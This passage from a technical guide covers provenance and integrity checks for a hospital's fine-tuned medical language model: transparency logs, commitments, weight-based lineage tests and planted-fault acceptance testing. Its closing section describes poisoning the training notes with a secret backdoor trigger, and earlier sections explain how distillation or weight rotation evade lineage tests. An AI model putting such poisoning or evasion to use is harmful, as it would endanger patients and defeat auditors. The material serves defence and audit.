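When the hospital or an auditor needs to check the entry, the contractor gives them r and the digest. Without r, nobody can test guesses against C. The public can no longer see whether two entries concern the same dataset, so it can't look for conflicting records.

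Names need a different method, because monitors have to find all the entries for one model. Valsorda uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. The log then contains a coded name for the discharge model, which the hospital can get from the key holder and search for. A competitor can't compute the codes for a list of likely names.

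*Speranza* (2023) instead hides signers' identities behind cryptographic commitments. Package names and the rules on who may sign remain public, so any user can audit any package. This would protect the contractor's employees but wouldn't hide that the hospital is a customer.

#### Revealing part of a record

The contractor can also build a small hash tree from the fields of one record and register only its root. If the training record has eight fields, the contractor can show a regulator the digest of D with an inclusion proof of three digests and keep the learning rate secret. The proof includes the digest of a neighbouring field, so each field needs its own random number to prevent anyone from guessing its value from the digest.

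The regulator still can't tell whether a hidden field lists a second dataset. Either someone the regulator trusts must read the whole record, or the contractor must prove in zero knowledge that the hidden fields list no other dataset.

#### Restricted access

In an access-controlled log, the hospital, the contractor and the regulator can read every entry, while others see at most the checkpoints. These three can still run every check on the log, but an independent researcher can't discover a false record. The service's operator also sees whatever the signers submit.

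Reporting a missing entry can also leak information. Some logs issue a signed promise to add an entry later. If the operator breaks the promise, the hospital has to publish it as evidence, which reveals the record. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) offers a zero-knowledge proof that a promised entry is missing, without revealing which one. The operator then at least knows that something is wrong and can change its keys.

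| Method | What the public sees | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The signer, the time and a random-looking value | Which model or dataset the entry concerns |
| Coded names | How many entries share a code | Which model the code stands for, unless the key holder helps |
| Partial disclosure | A root and the revealed fields | The hidden fields |
| Access-controlled log with public witnesses | The log's size and root | Any individual entry |

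A private log of commitments with outside witnesses is probably the hospital's best choice for the records of F and Q. The maker of B has little to hide and should use a public log.

### Proving when a record existed

The start and finish times in a training record are the contractor's own claims. To have them partly confirmed, the contractor can send the digest of the signed record to a timestamp authority, which signs the digest together with the current time. The signature proves that the record existed by then, though it could be much older.

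Signatures made by logging in depend on such timestamps, because their certificates expire within minutes and a verifier has to know that the signature was made before the certificate expired. Version 1 of Rekor supplied a signed time with each entry, but version 2 doesn't, so the signer has to get one from a separate authority. NVIDIA's program will not sign without it.

To prove that a record isn't older than it seems, the contractor can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the log's latest root. If the training record contains the root published at 09:00 on 9 June and an authority timestamps the record at 10:02, the contractor must have written the record within those 62 minutes, but could still have trained F a week before.

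A stronger method is to derive the run's random seed from the root. The order of the examples, and therefore F's digest, then depends on a number that didn't exist before 09:00. A deterministic rerun would confirm that the contractor used that seed. If the two sides agree in advance which root to use, this method also prevents the contractor from trying fifty seeds and delivering the best result.

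A corrupt timestamp authority can backdate a record, so the hospital may want timestamps from two authorities. An entry's position in the log also helps check when someone registered it, but doesn't show when the signer made the record, because signers can submit old records late.

#### Committing to the data before training

If the contractor registers D's digest only after training, it can look for a dataset that supports the account it wants to give. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) gives a simple example of a fake training history, in which the trainer claims the run started from the finished weights. A verifier must therefore restrict which histories it accepts. For F, the starting weights must match B's digest, and D's digest must be in the log before the run starts.

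*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains how commitments hinder forgers who alter the training data to make false checkpoints look genuine. A commitment forces the forger to create the altered data for every step before submitting the proof, instead of only for the steps that the verifier decides to repeat. This makes forgery more work, but not impossible.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that follows this order. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights and to a hash tree of document identifiers. After each step or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer records the batch, the test results and a commitment to the new weights, and a hash chain links the entries. The identifiers have to be digests of the documents, because if they were only serial numbers, someone could rewrite a document without changing the tree's root.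 The paper acknowledges that the ledger can't show that the training happened as recorded.

A dishonest contractor might also register commitments to twenty datasets and later open whichever is most convenient. The hospital should require exactly one commitment for each run and reject the run if the log contains more than one under the contractor's identity.

The same approach makes it harder to hide failed evaluations. The hospital can withhold the test questions until the evaluator has registered Q's digest. If the log contains five such entries but there is only one report, the hospital can ask what happened in the other four tests. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the questions could still test later versions in private, so each attempt needs new questions.

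## Comparing a declared lineage with the weights

Layouts and logs work on records, so they can't help if nobody made a record or if the signer lied in it. B's maker may have published nothing about B's origin, and B could descend from a model with a known backdoor or a licence that forbids medical use. Or suppose the contractor has already fine-tuned B for another hospital and, to save time, trains F from that fine-tuned model but names B in the record. F might then repeat phrases from the other hospital's notes, yet the signature, the digests and the layout check would all pass.

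The weights themselves offer separate evidence. Statistical tests can often show whether one model descends from another, and the contractor doesn't have to cooperate.

### How often lineage is missing or wrong

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent but doesn't require them to do so or check what they enter. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on the hub, but could use only the relations that uploaders had logged. These included 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child.

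Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a named parent for 29.6% of 1.92 million models and a declared training dataset for only 7.1%. The newest count, in *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026. Only 25.8% had usable information about a parent, and even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Base models, which have no parent, explain little of the gap, because Lan and colleagues report that 99.6% of models are fine-tuned.

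Language models appear better documented. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 of them and found text naming a starting model for 93%, but the text was often only the path to a temporary folder on someone's computer. After removing names they couldn't trace to a model, they had 150,951 parent-child pairs.

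The share of declared parents that are false is much less clear. Lan and colleagues report that users frequently copy the information from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage, but they give no rate. A few cases have become public. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) mentions one of them, Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

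### Why weights keep traces of a parent

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Two such runs end with unrelated weights even if the models behave alike, because a vast number of different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

Cosine similarity measures how close two models are. If b and f are the weights of B and F, each written as one long list, then

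cos(b, f) = Σ bᵢfᵢ / (√Σbᵢ² · √Σfᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as long as b, in a direction unrelated to b, the similarity is 1/√1.0025, or 0.999. The similarity between two unrelated lists of 500,000 random numbers centred on zero would rarely exceed 0.004. An ordinary fine-tuned model is therefore easy to match with its parent. Detecting disguised weights, or telling a parent from a sibling, is harder.

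### Comparing weights

modelDNA, a free tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, needs access to both models' files but reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. It samples about half a million weights for each type of matrix, always at the same positions, so it can compare any two models of the same shape. Besides cosine similarity, it compares the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs.

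The test compared 15 models with 8 possible parents, which gave 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 unrelated pairs. The tool identified all 13 true pairs and produced no false positives. But with only 107 unrelated pairs, its actual false positive rate could still be almost 3%.

Quantization hardly affects the comparison. A 4-bit version of the open model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with its full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The hospital could therefore use this comparison on Q and F.

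The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merge. It takes samples of the merged model, the two fine-tuned models F₁ and F₂ and their shared ancestor B, subtracts B from the other three, and uses least squares to find the scaling factors that fit best. Subtracting B is essential because F₁ and F₂ are otherwise too similar for the calculation to separate. For one public merge, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. The method could reveal an undeclared medical model in F, but only if the hospital includes that model among the candidates.

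A similarity score between two models means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer spread of weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

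Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old model's answers, because the new model inherits behaviour but no weights. Rearranging or rotating the weights without changing the model's behaviour can also hide direct similarity, although the singular values may still match. Even without an attacker, a comparison may not distinguish between closely related parents. For example, a model fine-tuned from one version of Mistral-7B may match another version equally well.

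### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

If a company offers a model only over the internet, an outsider has to test the model's lineage from its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to" because almost every model continues them the same way.

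They then repeat the comparison with control models, which are similar in kind to the supposed parent but unrelated to the suspect. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees significantly more often with the supposed parent than with any control. For example, if F matched B on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410, the gap would be nearly ten standard errors.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90% of related pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related. Li, Zeng and colleagues later ran it on 176 language models in *Witness Overlap* (2026). It found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

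Heavy fine-tuning, or a provider who deliberately alters the answers, can lower the agreement to the level of the controls and hide a real descendant. Poorly chosen controls cause false matches. For example, if B is a medical model and none of the controls are, any other medical model may look like B's descendant. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of this kind, requires next-token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect. It assumes the provider doesn't know which prompts the tester will use.

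### Using the order of the training data

Language models tend to memorize late training examples better than early ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues use it to test lineage. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then checks whether that probability rises with the example's position in the training order.

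If the parent's maker shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model will favour the later ones only by chance. The tester can therefore calculate the risk of a false match without control models. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.06 would occur by chance about once in a billion tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and for all but six the risk was around one in 100 million or lower.

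The tester needs the exact training order, which few developers publish, and a way to obtain probabilities from the suspect model. Extended further training can erase the pattern. A model that another company trained from scratch on the same data in the same published order would also match, even though it isn't a descendant.

### Checking a claimed parent and child

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, look at what changed between two models as well as what stayed the same. For a parent P, a child C and the weights S from which P's own training started, they construct an extra model:

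E = S + P − C

E is meant to represent what C lost or altered during fine-tuning. If C really came from P, the knowledge in C and E together should account for the knowledge in P. For language models, the test has three steps:

1. Ask P, C and E the same 300 questions, five times each, and convert each model's answers into a list of numbers.
2. Use a small network, trained on known pairs, to combine the lists for C and E.
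3. Compute the cosine similarity between the combined list and P's list.

In families of image classifiers, true parents mostly scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, and unrelated models below about 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore identifies relatives up to three generations apart, and a threshold of 0.7 identifies direct parents.

| Models tested | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs accepted |
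|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers of two designs | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| Image generators | 100% | 2% |
| 27 models from the Llama-3.1-8B family | 97% | 2% |
| 51 models from the Qwen2.5-1.5B family | 99% | 1% |
| 20 models from four other language families | 98–99% | 1–3% |

An older method that compares only weights recognised about 80% of related model pairs in the Llama and Qwen families and misclassified 21 to 33% of unrelated pairs as related.

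Shang and colleagues also considered someone who falsely presents a close relative of a model as its parent. In the Llama family, the true parent scored higher than a false one 97.7% of the time. They used siblings as stand-ins for grandparents in this test, so the figure may not hold for real grandparents.

The paper includes a proof that only true descendants can satisfy the relation between P, C and E. But the proof assumes that fine-tuning produces a kind of change that no unrelated pair can have. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the measured error rates are better evidence.

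Adding small random changes to the weights barely affected the test. Removing many of the weights weakened the test but also damaged the models. Distillation was more effective at evading the test. The parent image classifier had an accuracy of 90%, and the test recognised 76% of distilled copies with an accuracy of 65% and 36% of those with an accuracy of 49%. An attacker who knows the test questions can also train a language model to answer them differently, so the tester should keep a fresh set.

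The hospital may not be able to use this test on F, because the test requires the weights B's training started from, and makers rarely publish those. Shang and colleagues couldn't get them for Llama-3.1-8B, so they used Llama-3.1-8B itself as the starting point and tested models fine-tuned from it against models derived from those.

### Finding the direction of descent

A similarity score between models A and B is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether A came from B or B from A. Li and colleagues add a third model, which they call a witness, from the same family.

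Suppose two companies fine-tune the same parent for different tasks. In weight space, the directions from the parent to the two children are unrelated, so the cosine between them is near 0. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly align, because both involve undoing the first child's fine-tuning. The cosine between them is 0.71 if the two children moved equally far from the parent and at right angles to each other. The model with the lowest cosine is therefore probably the parent.

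In general, let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the length of the tested child's change divided by the witness's. The rule works when

ρ < λ/2

If the tested child's weights moved only a tenth as far as the witness's, a cosine of 0.05 between the two changes is enough to make the rule fail.

Li and colleagues tested 16 families with 176 language models in total. Averaged over these pairs, the cosine was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. A variant compares only the strongest directions of change in each matrix:

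| Task | All changes | Strongest directions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction between parent and child, one witness | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| The same, all available witnesses | 99.4% | 100% |
| Finding the family's original model | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Telling a parent and child from two siblings | 82.4% | 68.6% |

An earlier method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), got the direction right for 74.4% of the pairs and found the original model in only 3 of the 16 families. Witness Overlap also put the models in the right order in all five chains that Li and colleagues made by fine-tuning a model three times in a row. Witness Overlap still worked after they rounded the weights to 8 bits, but they did not report results for 4-bit models such as Q.

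The labels came from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, which is the information such tests are meant to check. Given so much agreement, most of the declared directions are probably right, but a wrong label would make a correct answer count as an error. Most pairs consisted of a base model and its direct descendant. Li and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to mislead the method, which requires a third model from the same family.

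### How this evidence compares with signed records

| Question | Signed records | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does F descend from B? | Yes, if the contractor told the truth | Very probably, unless someone disguised the weights |
| Which exact version of B? | The digest identifies it | Close versions may look the same |
| Did another model go into F? | Only if the contractor declared it | Possibly, if the tester has a copy of that model |
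| Did the contractor train on D? | The record gives D's digest | These tests can't tell |
| Did anyone evaluate Q? | The layout requires a report | Evaluation leaves no trace in the weights |

The tests don't depend on the contractor's honesty, but they make errors, which matter most when related models are rare. Suppose a test recognises 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepts 2% of other models. If a researcher scans 10,000 models, 100 of which descend from B, the test will flag 97 descendants and 198 unrelated models, so a match in such a scan is only a reason to look more closely.

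The hospital starts from a specific claim that is probably true. If it is 95% confident in the contractor's claim beforehand, a pass raises that confidence to 99.9%, and a failure lowers it only to 37%. After a failure, the hospital should therefore ask for an explanation or a rerun before accusing anyone.

### Checking that F descends from B

The hospital has full copies of B and F, so it doesn't need to sample them or rely on their answers. It could proceed as follows:

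1. Confirm that both models match their root digests, so that the result applies to the right files.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of B and F for each weight matrix, and do the same for F and a few unrelated models of the same shape. An ordinary fine-tuned model should score above 0.99 with B and near 0 with the others.
3. Download public models fine-tuned from B, especially medical ones. For each such model X, compute the cosine between F − B and X − B.
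4. Sign the results, with the digests of all the models and the version of the test program, as a property claim about F.

Step 3 applies the geometry of Witness Overlap to a different question. If F came directly from B, the cosine should be near 0 for most X. If the contractor started from X and then moved equally far in an unrelated direction, the cosine would be about 0.71. Two medical models may change in somewhat similar ways without any shared history, so the hospital should look for one X that stands out from the rest.

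The hospital doesn't need to test whether B or F came first, because it recorded B's digest before the contractor started work. Such a test is more useful for checking B's origin. If B's maker claims to have trained it from scratch, the hospital can compare B with older open models and, if one matches, use a third related model to estimate which of the two came first.

None of these steps would reliably expose the contractor who started from its private model for another hospital. F would still resemble B, and the hospital has no copy of the private model to use as X. Shang and colleagues' test might give F the lower score expected of a grandchild, but only if B's maker supplied the starting weights. A deterministic rerun from B is much stronger evidence, because its digest would not match F's if the contractor had started from other weights.

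## Testing whether a system meets the requirements

The surest way to test whether a record-keeping system detects tampering is to tamper with something and check the result. A system can compute digests, verify signatures and keep a log, yet still load an altered model because of one wrong setting. The hospital should run an acceptance test before it relies on its system, and again after each major update, by planting known faults in a copy of the pipeline.

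### Preparing the test

The copy of the pipeline needs its own keys and layout. It also needs a private log, because nobody can delete a false record from a public one. Everything else should match the real pipeline. The tester first runs the copy without any faults. If this run fails, later alarms are weak evidence that the system detected a planted fault. The tester then plants one fault at a time and restores the clean state after each.

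For each fault, the tester writes down in advance which check should fail, because the server may refuse a model for an unrelated reason. For example, if the tester flips a bit in Q, the server might refuse to load it only because the test certificate has expired, without detecting the flipped bit. A fault counts as detected only if the expected check fails and the server refuses the model, rather than just logging a warning.

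### Planted faults

| Fault | Requirement | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit near the end of Q's last weight file | R1 | The file's digest doesn't match the manifest |
| Add an adapter to Q's folder | R1 | The folder contains a file that isn't on the manifest |
| Let the training script read a second dataset and leave it out of the record | R2 | The log of opened files shows an undeclared input |
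| Quantize F′ but record F as the input | R2 | A rerun from F gives a different digest from Q's |
| Remove the evaluation record | R3 | The evaluation stage has no record and needs one |
| Evaluate F before quantization, then deploy Q | R3 | The evaluation's inputs don't include Q |
| Withdraw the quantization service's key, then let the service sign | R3 | The quantization stage has no valid record |
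| Deliver May's Q with all of May's records | R3 | No record has June's stage names |
| Show the hospital and the regulator different histories of the log | R2, R3 | One of the two checkpoints has too few countersignatures |

The position of the flipped bit matters because a faulty program might hash only the start of a large file or skip an incomplete last shard. The tester should therefore flip one bit in each shard and each small file, in separate runs. At 12 seconds per check, these runs take a few minutes for Q.

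The undeclared dataset test needs several versions. If the script opens an extra file on the contractor's platform, the log of opened files should show it. If someone pastes the extra notes into D instead, the log shows only D, but D's digest no longer matches the one from intake. If the contractor trains F on a laptop and uses the platform only to sign a false record, neither check detects the fault, so the hospital needs the deterministic rerun.

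After withdrawing the service's key, the tester should also give the server the old layout, which still has a valid signature and hasn't expired. In-toto doesn't detect this, so the old layout will pass unless the hospital has added its own version check.

To test the log with two histories, the tester builds two trees of eight records that differ only in record 3 and signs both roots with the log's key. Suppose the hospital and the regulator each require countersignatures from 7 of 10 witnesses. The tester can have three dishonest witnesses sign both roots. The seven honest witnesses each sign only one, so at most one root can reach seven signatures. The hospital or the regulator must reject the other.

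### Checks that pass when evidence is missing

A check should fail if it can't find the evidence it needs, but it's easy to write one that passes instead. NVIDIA's *artifact verification*, a set of instructions for checking its AICR software, describes such a case. AICR's records should be in the same registry as the software, but GitHub also has a copy of the provenance. Unless the user adds a particular option, the verification command reads GitHub's copy, so it would succeed even if the upload to the registry had silently failed.

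The shortened code for loading a model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* is another example. It computes a digest and then marks the model as verified without comparing the digest with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. The paper's algorithm for very large models does include the comparison, so the omission may just be a result of the shortening. But anyone who copied the code as printed would have a check that accepts altered models.

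The tester should try each of the following and confirm that the server refuses the model:

- delete the signature file
- delete the transformation records but keep the signature
- supply a validly signed manifest that lists no files
- leave the expected signer blank
- supply an evaluation record with no inputs
- make the verification program crash

When testers disconnect the log, the server should still load a model that has a stored receipt, because it can check the receipt offline, but it should refuse to load a model without one.

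### False alarms

The tester also needs to check that harmless changes pass, such as copying Q to another disk, restarting the server, renewing the layout, and loading Q after its signing certificate has expired. Scores of 93.8% and 94.1% from two honest evaluators should pass too.

Download problems are a common reason for a genuine model to fail a signature check. IBM tells users to fetch a Granite model's large files with git-lfs, which stores them separately from the rest, before checking the signature. Otherwise, the folder may contain small placeholders instead of the weights, and the check will fail. IBM's verification command also ignores two items that git uses for its own records, which would otherwise count as unsigned files.

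If 40 servers each restart once a day, they run 14,600 checks a year, so even one false alarm per 1,000 checks means about 15 a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 loads of unmodified models without an alarm. At 12 seconds each, 40 servers can finish these in 15 minutes. Repeating identical loads tests little, though, because hashing an unchanged file gives the same digest every time. The hospital should spread the loads over several days and networks, and include a log outage.

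### How Atlas works

Atlas is a good system to assess because Spoczynski and colleagues wrote the seven requirements for it. Their prototype works with Kubeflow, a widely used program for running machine learning pipelines. A metadata collector runs in its own container beside each pipeline, hashes the input and output files, and tracks events that Kubeflow reports, such as changed parameters. The collector saves its records as C2PA manifests. Existing C2PA tools handled models poorly, so the team wrote its own library of about 2,300 lines.

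In Atlas, the pipeline runs inside Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment (TEE). A separate service obtains the hardware attestation, and the collector puts the attestation's hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a key generated in the TEE. The manifest then goes to a modified version of the Rekor log, which rejects entries without valid signatures and measurements. The log also stores known-good digests, which Atlas calls golden values. Atlas keeps linked hash trees for retraining cycles, and these can also cover separate pipelines.

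When a pipeline receives a file, Atlas checks the file, the run that produced it and the file's history in three stages. The first stage uses the golden values as the expected digests.

In the prototype, the verification service is part of the collector, which was easier to build. A hospital that used it would be relying on software on the contractor's side to check the contractor's records. The hospital should run its own copy of the verification service.

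#### The reported results

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines, one for BERT and one for BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mainly from generating manifests. At that rate, F's 55-minute run would take at most four and a half minutes longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel reduced it by up to 50%, compared with a version of Atlas without these features.

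The paper describes its measurements as preliminary, with more extensive ones planned. It gives only percentages for verification, so a designer can't work out how many seconds the 50% saving would be on a model like Q.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two of the same researchers, warns that a stored verification result can become outdated if someone later changes the model. The hospital should test for this by verifying Q, flipping one of its bits and verifying it again.

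### Applying the test to Atlas on paper

The Atlas paper includes a security analysis but reports no tests with planted attacks. The table therefore shows how Atlas should behave, based on the design in the paper and on the documentation and source code of a later release. Intel Labs has released Atlas as a free command-line program, and version 0.3.0 was the latest in July 2026.

| Fault | Design in the paper | Version 0.3.0 |
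|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit | Detected, because the digest differs from the golden value | Has a command for verifying models |
| Added file | Unclear, as the paper describes no check for extra files | Unclear |
| Undeclared dataset | Detected if the monitored pipeline opens it | In the published examples, users declare datasets by hand |
| False input in the quantization record | Detected if the collector hashes the real input and the TEE holds | TDX is optional |
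| Missing evaluation or swapped stages | Detected only if someone supplies a policy on stages | No listed command for such a policy |
| Revoked operator | Depends on a separate key-management system | The log check doesn't compare the signer with an expected one |
| Complete set of old records | Depends on whether someone withdraws the old golden values | Unclear |
| Log with two histories | Not covered, because Atlas trusts the log | The Rekor check verifies no inclusion or consistency proofs |

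Judging by its design, Atlas does well on R1 and R2 but leaves much of R3 to other software, such as an in-toto layout that the hospital would have to add.

The hardware evidence also has a gap, because F trains on eight GPUs but the prototype attests only the CPU. The later paper on GPU verification lists hardware attestation for GPU checks as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's extension of TDX to attached devices. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a framework that already covers CPUs and GPUs. Training across many machines, which B's maker probably needed, would require several TEEs to verify one another, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave this to future work.

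#### The released program

The README for Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* lists support for OMS signatures and the public Rekor log, but describes the code as unstable and not intended for production. The program is less automatic than the prototype. In *Atlas CLI Examples*, a user creates separate manifests for a dataset and a model, then links them by hand, so any dataset the user forgets is missing from the lineage. Several example commands include no signing key, so the tester should check whether verification rejects an unsigned manifest.

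According to the source file *rekor.rs*, the check against Rekor compares the manifest's digest with the log entry and verifies the signature against the certificate in that same entry. It returns the signer's identity but doesn't compare it with an expected one. An attacker could therefore sign a false manifest with their own key, register it and give the hospital the entry's number, and the check would pass. A hospital that uses this program has to check the identity and the inclusion proof separately.

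Intel Labs also offers its own log. Its *Atlas Transparency Log Service* (2025) describes inclusion and consistency proofs, which the Rekor check lacks. But in the examples, the client sends the proof back to the log server for verification. This doesn't protect against a dishonest log operator, who can reply that the proof is valid. The hospital should verify the proof itself, which takes only a few hashes.

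#### Other untested systems

Like Atlas, other papers often report no planted attacks. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that keeps signed records without TEEs. Users submit data, a model and settings but can't run their own code, so they can't interfere with the program that writes the records. Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

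The abstract reports that the platform reliably detects unauthorized changes to all artifacts. The paper explains the defence against each kind of attack but doesn't list any changes the team planted or report how many the platform detected. The platform also supports only a few kinds of TensorFlow job, so the contractor couldn't use it to train F.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* found a similar pattern across 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and record-keeping. Many propose a design or prototype, but fewer test one under realistic production conditions. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for results from tests with planted faults, and run those tests itself if the vendor has none.

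### Comparing four systems

| System | R1: altered files | R2: records of transformations | R3: stages and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Yes, for files on the manifest, from signing onwards | No | Only the signer of the files |
| SLSA build provenance | Yes, for the outputs of a build | Yes, but the list of dependencies may be incomplete | The builder of each artifact, but not the order of stages |
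| in-toto | Yes, for artifacts that the layout's rules cover | Yes, if operators report truthfully | Yes, with a carefully written layout |
| Atlas | Yes, through golden values | Yes, with hardware evidence from the processor | Links stages together but needs a separate policy |

The hospital can cover all three requirements by combining OMS, SLSA provenance and an in-toto layout, each of which is more mature than Atlas. Atlas mainly adds hardware evidence, which the hospital can also get from a TEE without adopting the rest of Atlas.

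A "yes" in the table means that a system can supply the evidence, not that a particular model meets the requirement. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues against automatically treating a signed SLSA or in-toto record as proof that a requirement is satisfied or a system is safe. The hospital still has to compare the record with its own expectations.

### What organisations use in late 2026

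Signing files is the most widely used of these measures. NVIDIA's catalogue has shipped signed models since March 2025, and CoSAI describes it as the first major hub to do so at scale. IBM calls its signing of Granite models experimental and warns that updates may break it. Hugging Face lets uploaders decide whether to sign their models, so only some models there are signed.

The companies with the most advanced models take part in this work, but there is much less evidence that they apply it to their own models. Google employees were among the editors of CoSAI's paper on signing, and employees of Anthropic and IBM co-chaired the committee that oversees its technical work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models over the internet, so customers have no files to check. A company may well keep signed records internally, but outsiders can't verify them unless it publishes them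 or provides hardware attestations from its servers.

Transformation records are much rarer, as Liu and Tsai's survey of quantized models showed. Layouts for models are probably rarer still, because they need records from every stage.

#### Maturity levels

CoSAI's three maturity levels correspond roughly to the requirements:

| Level | What the organisation does | Requirement it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
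| 1: Basic artifact integrity | Signs each model as a closed package | R1 |
| 2: Signature chaining and lineage | Links each model's signature to those of the models and data it depends on | Part of R2 and R3 |
| 3: Structured attestations and policy | Records how it made the model and lets software check the records against a policy | R2, and R3 if the policy covers stages and operators |

Organisations at different levels will have to work together, and CoSAI wants systems to keep whatever partial checks they can. The hospital can demand level 3 from its contractor and accept level 1 for B, but its policy should name B as the exception. If the software skipped any missing record, an attacker could delete F's training record and the software would treat F as a level 1 model.

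The levels describe what an organisation produces and don't measure how well its checks work. An organisation with detailed level 3 records can still fail the test in which one bit is flipped.

#### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, but those logs cover how a system runs rather than how it was built. A program that only summarises notes may not count as high-risk, whereas one that is part of a medical device often does. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, so the hospital should confirm which dates apply.

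The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the models and where the data came from. Open models are exempt from much of this unless they pose a systemic risk, so B's maker may have to provide only a public summary of its training data and a copyright policy. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

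Neither law requires file digests, transformation records or layouts, so a provider could meet a documentation duty with a written report that nobody can check against the model. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that signed records would help companies demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Such records would also make an inspector's work easier. For now, the hospital has to put most of these requirements into its contracts.

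### Harms that pass every test

Suppose someone with access to the hospital's export adds 250 notes poisoned with a secret trigger to D before intake, about 0.6% of the 40,000 notes. The hospital signs D's digest, the contractor trains on that dataset, and a rerun reproduces F bit for bit. The evaluator's questions don't contain the trigger, so Q gets a good score. Every record is true, and none of the planted-fault tests would have revealed a weakness.

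Souly and colleagues' 2025 result with about 250 poisoned documents suggests that this is realistic. The larger models needed about as many poisoned documents as the smaller ones, despite being trained on far more clean text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It's less certain that the same number would be enough for a subtler attack, such as leaving out drug allergies. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which is more relevant to F.

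Record-keeping systems aren't designed to detect poisoned or biased data. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that such data will pass their platform's checks if its format is valid, because the platform doesn't assess the quality of the data or the intent behind it. They suggest outside audits and tools that look for poisoned examples. Such tools would help, but an attacker can write poisoned notes that look like ordinary ones.

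A dishonest producer can also pass. B's maker could train on a poisoned dataset and declare that same dataset under a harmless name, so Atlas would find no undeclared input. A TEE would confirm that the approved program trained on the declared dataset, but not that the dataset was safe.

#### What the records are still good for

Records are much more useful once someone notices the harm. Suppose doctors find that Q leaves out drug allergies whenever a note contains a certain phrase. An investigator reruns the quantization and reproduces Q's digest, then reruns the fine-tuning and reproduces F's. The matches show that neither original run introduced anything unrecorded, so the cause is probably in B, D or the recorded software.

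If D's notes came from eight wards and the record lists each ward's export separately, the investigator can retrain F eight times, leaving out one ward each time. At about $22 per run, this costs about $176. If the fault disappears when one ward's notes are left out, the investigator can examine that ward's notes. If the fault appears in all eight versions, B is the most likely source, though the attacker may have poisoned several wards' notes.

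Signed claims also help assign responsibility. If the hospital removes B's maker from its list of trusted signers, every model from that maker will fail its next check. An attacker who wants to hide their involvement may have to compromise several parties, such as the training platform and the service that issues its certificates.

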